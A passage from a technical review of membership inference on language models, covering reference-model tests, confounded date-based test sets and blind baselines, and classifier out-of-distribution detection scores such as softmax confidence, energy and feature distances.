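| Min-K%++ | none | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Reference ratio | checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
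| Reference ratio | AI2 run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Reference ratio | AI2 run with the data in the same order | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Scores that don't use a reference model are nearly useless on these pairs. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such scores mostly measure how surprising a document is, and the documents in each pair were matched for surprise.

A good reference model greatly improves detection, even if it is not a perfect match. The reference in the last row matches the target in everything except the inserted documents, so no real investigator could have it. But a model trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well. An outsider could in principle train such a model if the developer published the recipe, though reproducing the exact mixture of data may be difficult.

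Yet even the best reference caught only 3.8% of members, because gains vary too much between documents. The partners, which the model never trained on, gained 0.0243 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. If their gains followed a bell curve, 1% of them would exceed 0.091. The inserted documents gained only about 0.046 on average, half that threshold.

Banaei and colleagues improved detection somewhat by dividing each document's reference ratio by an estimate of its statistical error, which depends on how many tokens the document has and how much the result varies between them. This "standardised ratio" detected 8.8% of members at the same FPR, with almost the same AUC.

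Bayes' rule shows what one result of the ordinary reference ratio is worth. If a document is equally likely to be a member or a non-member before the test, then

P(member | flagged) = (0.5 × 0.038) / (0.5 × 0.038 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 79%

P(member | not flagged) = (0.5 × 0.962) / (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

In other words, out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test flags 38 members and 10 non-members. A flag is some evidence that a document was in the training data, though more than one in five flagged documents are non-members. The lack of a flag is almost no evidence that a document wasn't in the training data, because the test also fails to flag 962 of the 1,000 members.

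Even odds are also a generous assumption. If only 5% of the suspected documents are members, a flagged document has just a 17% chance of being one. If 0.2% are members, which is about the share of training positions that Banaei and colleagues replaced, the chance is 0.8%.

### StackExchange posts and arXiv papers

The 3.8% figure comes from using one threshold for every kind of document. Non-member arXiv papers had the highest scores, so they largely set that threshold, and short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had to exceed it too. Banaei and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each kind of document, which is possible if the tester knows a document's kind and has non-members of the same kind to compare it with.

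At a false positive rate of 1% within each group, the test then detected 52.0% of StackExchange posts, 12.7% and 8.5% of pages in the two Wikipedia groups, and 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average over all groups was 16.5%, or 31.4% with the standardised ratio. The figures for single groups are rough because each threshold depends on a few high-scoring non-members.

Training on a document had a similarly small effect on the scores of StackExchange posts (+0.0251) and arXiv papers (+0.0232). The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less, so the effect was easier to detect in them.

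Longer documents can be easier to test, but only up to a point. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 when Banaei and colleagues used only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they used 4,096, but using the rest of each paper barely raised it further. More text reduces the noise from individual tokens but cannot remove the differences between papers, which made up most of the variation.

### Papers outside the training data also became more probable

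Banaei and colleagues held out some arXiv papers from both training runs, but these papers still gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the +0.0232 effect of inserting a paper. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts gained 0.0066.

The shift probably occurred because the new run trained on other arXiv papers, which supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Training on more scientific papers makes a model better at predicting scientific papers in general. Part of the shift could also come from small technical differences between the two runs, which used different numbers of processors and different code for one calculation. Reordering the data has very little effect on average; two AI2 runs with different seeds differed by 0.0001 on documents of this kind.

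An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and nearly two-thirds of that would have happened without it:

0.065 (total gain) ≈ 0.042 (trained on similar papers) + 0.023 (trained on this paper)

If a paper is more probable under a model than under a reference, the total increase is evidence that the model trained on something like that paper, but not necessarily on the paper itself. To conclude that it did, an investigator needs to know how much the probability of similar papers outside the training data changed. The coin flip provided this comparison, because the two papers in each pair had the same chance of being inserted.

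Skipping this step can produce confident mistakes. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had inserted. The test classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not fix this, because the difference between the two sources is systematic and does not average out.

### Thirteen pairs are enough for a collection

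With a fair comparison, however, averaging is very effective. The difference in gain within a pair had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the mean was 0.71 standard deviations above zero. Averaging over n pairs divides the standard deviation by √n. For a test that wrongly accuses an innocent collection 5% of the time and detects a guilty one 80% of the time, the usual approximation is

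n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13 pairs. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Banaei and colleagues checked the result by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs at random from their data, and detected training in 81% of the draws.

The quality of the reference matters here as well. Detection took 14 pairs when the reference was the AI2 run with a different data order, but 87 when it was the checkpoint from before mid-training. Needing so few documents helps a publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on its archive, provided that the publisher also has comparable documents that were certainly not in the training data. In a real dispute, that condition may be harder to meet than finding 13 documents. The publisher would need something like unpublished articles of the same kind and period, and these may differ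 from the published ones because articles are not chosen for publication at random.

### Repetition

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | +0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | +0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | +0.1593 | 79% |

With 32 copies, the effect reached +0.7258, about 31 times that of a single copy. Detection improved more slowly than the effect because the differences between papers also grew. There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, so one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold, which makes the last column approximate.

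This agrees with the results of Hayes and colleagues on repeated passes through the data. A document that many websites have copied is much easier to detect than one that appeared once. But even after eight exposures, if only 0.2% of the candidate papers were in the training data, just 13% of the flagged papers would be.

### Forgetting, and what survives it

The model had forgotten a great deal by the end of mid-training, as shown by the checkpoints that AI2 and Banaei and colleagues had both saved every 1,000 updates. The final model alone would not have revealed this, because documents from early in the run had left about as strong a trace in it as documents from late in the run.

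The trace of a document was absent before the update that used it, jumped up afterwards, and then faded. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the trace peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of that remained at the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018. The early documents had a larger effect because the learning rate was higher, but more of it faded because much more training followed. The first measurement came about 500 updates after the insertion on average, so the real peaks were higher and the real declines larger.

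The two trends cancelled out because of how the learning rate fell in this run, and they may not cancel out in other models. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts a model trained on last were easier to identify. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the same tendency in other language models and used it to detect copied models. A developer who suspects that someone has copied its model can check whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples that came later in the developer's training run. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, because the developer's training order was random.

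Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models that other people had adapted from the Pythia and OLMo families. In all but six cases, the chance that an independent model would show so strong a correlation was about one in a hundred million or less. The probabilities of single examples were noisy, and the pattern became clear only over many of them. So an effect too weak to identify one document can still be good evidence about a whole training run.

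Developers usually train a model further after mid-training, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full procedure for this to both their model and the control. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. The documents with the strongest signal before this training were often not those with the strongest signal after it. StackExchange posts lost their advantage, as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

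These results all come from one fairly small model and one stage of its training. Every inserted document began at the start of a block of training text, which probably made the documents easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues tested only scores based on token probabilities and left open whether the network's internal activations contain more evidence.

### When a model completes a text word for word

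Many commercial models don't return probabilities, but a tester can still give one the beginning of a document and see how closely its output matches the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* turns this into a score. The tester samples many continuations, measures how much of the real ending each one reproduces in long enough runs of words, and keeps a summary such as the highest value. On a set of Wikipedia excerpts, the method reached an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, though the excerpts in the training data also differed in date from the others.

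An exact continuation of a long passage looks like much stronger evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce the right words by luck. To test this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and found about 150,000 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

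The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. For the examples the researchers looked up, the deletion had missed near-copies in the training data that differed by a few characters or words. They then removed any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and about 1% of the completions remained. These were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

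Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They took texts that were too recent to be in a model's training data, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and trained the model briefly on the copies. In one version they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original exactly.

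By the usual overlap rule, the original was not in the training data, but most people would probably say that the model had trained on it anyway. The definition is therefore part of the problem. A looser one would count the near-copies as members, but a completion would then show only that the content reached the model in some form, not that a particular copy did, such as the one on a newspaper's own website.

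A model's failure to complete a text is even weaker evidence about whether it was trained on that text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, of which 713 actually were. For each of the 713, they calculated how many attempts a tester would need to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token passage at least once, given the 50 tokens before it. The easiest passage would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

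## When does a membership test detect the kind of text instead?

A membership test can score well by detecting the kind of text whenever members and non-members differ in something besides whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which someone adds "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every training text and to none of the others. A program that looks for this phrase would identify the members almost perfectly without using the model.

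Researchers made subtler versions of this mistake for several years. Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for scores that need no reference model, but these scores barely beat guessing on the matched pairs of Banaei and colleagues.

### Old pages as members, new pages as non-members

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need texts that were certainly in the training data and texts that certainly were not. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Shi, Ajith and colleagues used dates. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, they built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. They counted 394 pages from before 2017 as members, because most language models train on Wikipedia, and 394 pages created after 1 January 2023 as non-members, because a model released in 2022 cannot have trained on them.

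In "Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models", the Min-K% score reached an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA. The paper then used the score to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. It set a threshold using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. The score separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.88. When applied to 100 other copyrighted books, the threshold flagged more than half of the excerpts from nearly 90% of them.

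The labels in these test sets are probably right, but old and new texts differ in other ways too. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorisation as the effect of including a text in the training data. Let s₁ be the score a text gets if the model trained on it, and s₀ the score it would get otherwise. A comparison of old members with new non-members then measures the sum of two things:

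(average s₁ of old pages − average s₀ of new pages) = (average s₁ − s₀ of old pages) + (average s₀ of old pages − average s₀ of new pages)

The first term on the right is memorisation, and the second is the difference between old and new pages. For example, suppose old pages average −2.30 nats per token but would have averaged −2.32 if the model had not been trained on them, while new pages average −2.60. Training on the old pages accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.30 gap. The rest could arise because the new pages mention people and events that the model has never encountered. In that case, the test mostly detects which source a page came from, which is the OOD question.

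*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, by Duan and colleagues, shows how much the dates of non-members can affect a membership test. They tested the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile has a separate test set from the same sources, so members and non-members can be very similar. On its Wikipedia pages, a reference-model score had an AUC of 0.579 for the largest model. When Duan and colleagues kept the same model and score but replaced the non-members with pages created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.796. The new pages shared an average of 13.9% of their seven-word runs with the training data, compared with over 30% for the original non-members. Duan and colleagues concluded that a threshold chosen with the newer pages tests for date instead of membership.

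### Guessing membership without the model

A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) and *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) both used blind baselines and came out in the same week of June 2024.

Das and colleagues first tried a very simple rule on WikiMIA, which was to call an excerpt a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which looks at the words in a text but ignores their order, and it caught 94.7%. They beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined, including these six:

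| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Older books and books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers from before March 2023 and from that month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
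| Project Gutenberg books added before and after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned images from two related web collections | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Meeus and colleagues looked at which words distinguished members from non-members. On WikiMIA, where their own classifier had an AUC of 0.99, these words were mostly years. For the books, the words included fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were formatted differently in the two groups.

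Some of these test sets came from researchers who had tried to prevent the problem. Both groups of books in the table from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, were originally published between 1850 and 1910. But the library had changed the template text it adds to each book, including a link that once ended in ".htm" and later in ".html". Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book to remove such text, and their classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. The books added to the library later had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

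Even texts dated one month apart differ somewhat. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". GPT-4 came out that March, and "iccvfinalcopy" is a marker from a template for a conference with a March deadline.

An attack that scores below a blind baseline might still be detecting some real evidence of membership, but these test sets cannot show whether it is. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on such sets. They re-tested several on six parts of the Pile, using the Pile's own test set for non-members, and every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54.

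Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a different fair comparison. Developers shuffle training data, so texts used shortly before a checkpoint should be no different in kind from those used after it. For a Pythia checkpoint, Wang and colleagues treated the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Their blind baselines had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.505, and six published attacks had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

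The review *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (November 2026) found that test sets assembled after training were still a recurring pattern.

### Removing near-copies from one side only

A random split is also imperfect because many non-members share long passages with the training data. When Duan and colleagues removed every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word runs with members, the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792.

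This apparent improvement is misleading because the filter had made the non-members unusual. Meeus and colleagues ran their blind classifier on the same filtered sets, and its AUC was 0.78 for the biomedical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, compared with about 0.5 before filtering. Removing near-copies leaves the non-members that are least like other text, while the members still include plenty of ordinary text. Duan and colleagues had themselves warned against using the filter to build test sets. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random, which only the developer can do.

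### Test sets matched for quality, date and vocabulary

A researcher who starts work after a model is trained can instead choose members that resemble the filtered non-members. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine kinds of text from the OLMo 2 models' training data.

They started with non-members from the same sources as the training data, and rejected any text if 20% or more of its 13-grams appeared anywhere in that data. The average overlap in the remaining texts was 5.31%. They then matched members to them in three ways:

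- **Quality.** The developers had used only text above certain quality thresholds, such as StackExchange posts with enough votes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues took members from just above each threshold and non-members from just below it.
- **Date.** Where dates were available, they matched the average date and the spread of dates.
- **Vocabulary.** They searched for a set of members whose word frequencies were as close as possible to those of the non-members.

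On these matched sets, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on each kind of text. Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the highest AUC, 0.68. One was the zlib ratio, which is among the oldest and simplest tests. The other had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of text. Its AUC fell to 0.61 when the examples came from other kinds, which suggests that part of what it had learned was specific to the kind of text.

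To see what mismatching does, they re-drew the members at random for seven kinds of text, keeping only the number of texts and the total length the same. Mismatching raised the AUC of one test by 0.42, but it sometimes lowered the AUC instead. On web pages about mathematics, the plain loss score's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib ratio's fell by 0.31. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct results from a mismatched set, and even the ranking of the tests is unreliable.

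Collections of mathematics problems written for teaching or testing models raise the 0.68 average. Among the more effective tests, the average AUC was 0.86 for these collections and 0.59 for everything else. The number of copies in the training data doesn't explain the difference. One set of worked solutions had an AUC of 0.90 with an average of 1.25 copies of each text, while ordinary web pages had an AUC of 0.62 with nine copies. The blind baseline was near 0.5 for the mathematics problems too, so the models may really retain more of them. However, that baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and could miss a difference in how predictable the problems are.

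### Counting the copies

If a test detects training, its score should usually rise with the number of times the model trained on a text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, checked this on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data. A public index gives the exact number of times any string appears in each family's data.

Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels and scored them by their loss under a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. More copies did not make the sentences easier to identify:

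| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 |
| 10–99 | 0.59 |
| 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The last row is based on only twelve lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

Most of the non-members in this comparison were members with one word changed, such as "house" to "cottage". Nik Khah checked that none of the edited sentences appeared in the training data. These edits control for author, subject and length, which are the same as in the originals. In over 90% of pairs, the model's loss was lower on the original than on the edit, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. A test that compared each original with its own edit would therefore have looked like an excellent membership detector.

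But the gap was the same, within the margin of error, for sentences that had appeared fewer than ten times and for those that had appeared hundreds of times. If the gap came from memory, it should have grown with the number of copies. More likely, the author's word usually suits the sentence better than the replacement. In Nik Khah's example, a model that has trained on a lot of English will assign a higher probability to Jane Austen's "quite a week" than to "rather a week", whether or not it trained on that sentence.

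### The same sentence in two model families

Comparing different sentences always risks comparing how predictable they are. Nik Khah therefore also ran each sentence through one model from each family and calculated two differences:

- the loss under OLMo 2 minus the loss under Pythia
- the logarithm of the number of copies in OLMo 2's data minus the logarithm of the number in Pythia's

If training on more copies lowers the loss, sentences that are relatively common in OLMo 2's data should have a relatively low loss under OLMo 2. The difficulty of each sentence largely cancels out because both models are tested on the same words. The method needs sentences that are common in one collection and rare in the other. There were plenty of these, as the ratio between the two counts varied about 27-fold across the middle 80% of the 747 sentences.

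Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel, in case some authors were easier for one model family to predict. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that more copies always went with a lower loss, and 0 would mean no relation. For models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.084, which would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. For models with about 13 billion, it was −0.065, which would arise by chance about 6.7% of the time. Squaring −0.084 gives about 0.007, so the number of copies accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

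This probably understates the effect of training. The index misses copies that differ by even a comma, and it does not cover the mid-training stage of OLMo 2. Errors in the counts tend to push a correlation towards zero. The method also mostly compares more copies with fewer, while a membership test has to compare some with none. Even so, a strong effect of copies on the loss at these levels should have been visible in 747 sentences.

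### Why fame and exposure go together

Sentences with thousands of copies should show a larger effect, but they are hard to compare across the two model families, because literary sentences copied that often are famous and a famous line is common in any large collection of web text. All twelve of Nik Khah's famous lines were more common in OLMo 2's data than in Pythia's, and the ratio between the counts varied only about sixfold across the lines. No line appeared thousands of times in one family's training data and hardly at all in the other's.

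A low loss on a famous line could therefore come from training on exact copies, or from other things that accompany fame, such as partial quotations, parodies and discussions of the line. The number of copies has only a weak effect where it varies independently of fame. These collections cannot separate the effect of copies from that of fame where the scores are high.

One result does favour memory. The gap between the twelve famous lines and their edited versions grew from 0.55 nats per token in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.79 and then 0.93 in the larger ones. All three models were tested on the same lines, so fame alone can't explain the growth, and larger models are known to memorise more. But the sample is only twelve lines, and the choice of non-members also affects the scores. When newly written modern sentences replaced the edits, the smallest model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94.

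### Weak tests or faint traces?

Weak tests partly explain the scores near 0.5 on fair test sets. Banaei and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both used good reference models to find traces of training that tests using less compute miss. Wang and colleagues left the method of Hayes and colleagues out of their benchmark because it needs too much compute.

The simple scores can detect membership when training leaves a strong enough trace. Meeus and colleagues tested them on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The members were made-up sequences that researchers had planted in its training data, and the non-members were other sequences generated in the same way. Min-K%'s AUC rose from 0.51 for sequences that appeared 10 times to 0.63 for those that appeared 1,000 times. A reference ratio's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.70.

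So a score near 0.5 on a fair test set means that this test cannot find the trace, though a stronger one might. But the high scores on WikiMIA would be hard to interpret however good the test was.

A stronger membership test can still detect the kind of text instead. Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who uses such an attack in court to accuse a company of training on sensitive data. The company could discredit the evidence by showing how often the attack flags similar records that the company never used. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since training on some scientific papers also makes the model assign higher probability to others.

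### Checks that make a result credible

The most reliable check is to decide at random, before training, which texts go in, as Banaei and colleagues did with their coin flips. If training is already over, a random test set released by the developer or a split around a checkpoint can serve the same purpose. Even and colleagues compare training one model on randomly chosen texts to a randomised trial, except that each text can also affect the others' scores. They compare WikiMIA to an observational study, in which the groups may have differed from the start.

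Even and colleagues also offer statistical corrections for observational comparisons. These work only if every kind of text had some chance of being in either group. A page about an event in 2023 had no chance of being in training data from 2022, so a correction for date has no similar members to compare it with.

Someone who can only separate members from non-members by date should at least choose texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues found that doing this with arXiv papers lowered the AUC of their blind classifier from 0.69 to 0.53. This method requires knowing the cutoff precisely and having a source that publishes enough around that date.

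Whatever the source of the texts, several blind baselines should do no better than chance, including at the low false-positive rate that the claim relies on. The image captions in Das and colleagues' table show why checking average performance is not enough. The researchers who built that set translated the non-member captions into English and selected groups that were hard to tell apart on average. But a few member captions contained characters that the translation program never produced, such as a non-breaking space, which made it possible to identify some members with confidence.

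Running the same test on a model that trained on neither group also helps. If the scores still separate the two groups, the difference is in the texts. The opposite control is to plant a sequence in the training data many times. If the test misses that sequence, its failure to detect other texts is little evidence that the model didn't train on them.

To prove that a model trained on a particular document, Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random text, adding a hidden random pattern (a watermark) to the data, or getting the model to reproduce the data. With planted text, the false-positive rate is easy to calculate. Suppose an author generates 100 random strings by the same method, publishes one at random with a novel, and keeps the other 99 secret. If a model never trained on the published string, that string has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, however strange the strings are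 and whatever else the model trained on.

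## How do classifiers flag unfamiliar inputs, and what do their scores measure?

A classifier gives every input one of its labels, even when none fits. To catch such inputs, researchers compute scores from the network's outputs or activations, and usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of fresh in-distribution inputs.

Most of these scores come from networks trained only to sort familiar inputs into classes. Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic mistake, because a network can learn everything that distinguishes its classes from one another without learning what distinguishes them from other inputs. The severity of this problem depends on the score.

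### Confidence in the predicted label

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and an input is flagged as unfamiliar when this value falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method as a simple starting point in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It needs only the trained network and some familiar inputs to set the threshold, and it assumes that the network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones.

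That was true on average in most of their tests. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score had an AUC of 0.95 for separating test images from photographs of scenes. For a network trained on MNIST digits, the AUC was 0.85 for separating test images from printed letters.

But the probabilities were misleading. The digit network had an average confidence of 92% on the printed letters and 91% on one kind of random noise. Detection worked only because confidence on real digits was usually higher. It worked less well for inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. For a network that labelled parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, the AUC was 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text.

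Even so, five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat.

### Energy keeps the size of the logits

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Here are two invented outputs from a network with three classes:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
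| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.0 |
| (14, 10, 9) | 0.976 | −14.0 |

The second set of logits is the first with 9 added to each. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e⁹, so the probabilities stay the same. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

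For the first row, the sum is 148.4 + 2.7 + 1 = 152.1, and its logarithm is about 5.0. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so an energy-based detector would rate the second input as much more familiar than the first.

Energy also needs only the trained network, and it assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network assigned a confidence of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photographed house number, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1. Over six unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR@95 (the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar) was 51% for softmax and 33% for energy. The average AUCs were close, at 0.909 for softmax and 0.919 for energy, and softmax had the higher AUC on two of the six datasets.

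Familiar inputs often have lower energy in practice, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and the table shows that two inputs can have the same probabilities and very different energies, so the loss doesn't fix the energy of any input. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of training inputs and that energy therefore indicates how probable an input is under the training distribution.

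### Unsure about the label or unfamiliar with the input

Li and colleagues object that scores based on logits measure how unsure a network is about which label to choose. A network can be unsure how to label a familiar input and can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues found many cases where networks were uncertain about images from the training distribution or confident about images from outside it. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and so fit more than one class, which makes networks' predictions uncertain. The AUC for separating these photographs from ones of classes outside ImageNet's thousand was only about 0.6. ImageNet networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet images, so every logit score the researchers tried did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. A small network trained on cars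 and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

These are hand-picked cases, but the averages are poor too. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three foreign datasets. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the detectors missed most of the foreign images. The average miss rate (FPR@95) was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy and two other logit scores.

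The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs, the detectors accepted 95% or 96% of the caption pairs, which is no better than guessing. But the caption pairs use the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and many users would want the network to answer them rather than flag them.

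Uncertainty about the label can also help identify mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same softmax score to separate a CIFAR-10 network's correct answers from its mistakes, with an AUC of 0.93. Someone deciding whether to trust a label may care more about whether it is correct than about where the image came from.

### Distance from the training data

Other detectors use the network's features, which are usually the activations in the layer just before the logits. They flag an input if its features are far from those of the training data.

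Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance. They first run the training set through the network and calculate the average feature vector μ_c for each class c. They also calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features vary around these averages. With h(x) for the features of an input, the score is

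M(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). Inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from that average in ordinary distance. With Σ⁻¹, the first has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1 and the second has a squared distance of (3/0.5)² = 36.

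The method needs the labelled training data at least once, to calculate the averages and the covariance. It also assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of trained networks and found they were not bell-shaped.

Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption by storing the features of every training input and measuring the distance to the k-th nearest one:

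r_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u_(k)‖

Here u(x) is the feature vector of the input, rescaled to length 1, and u_(k) is the k-th closest rescaled vector from the training set. For CIFAR-10, k is 50. The next table gives the FPR@95 of both distances on the same CIFAR-10 network.

| Foreign images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
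| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbours did better on average but worse on three of the five datasets. The Mahalanobis distance missed 6% of the images in one collection of scenes and 68% of those in another, so a good result on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another.

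The choice of k also affects how closely this method resembles a membership test. If k were 1, a training image would match its own stored features at a distance of zero, while a new image almost never would, so the detector would work like a lookup table of the training set. With k = 50, an image's own entry hardly affects the score, which measures how densely the stored features are packed around the image.

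### What the features leave out

Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and an input from another source can still have similar features. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on images of dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

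A better distance might not have helped much. To estimate the best that any distance could do, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. Each oracle was a linear classifier that learned from the network's features for both ImageNet images and foreign images. Real detectors have no foreign images to learn from. When tested on images they had not trained on, even the oracles could not fully separate ImageNet images from those in the harder foreign datasets.

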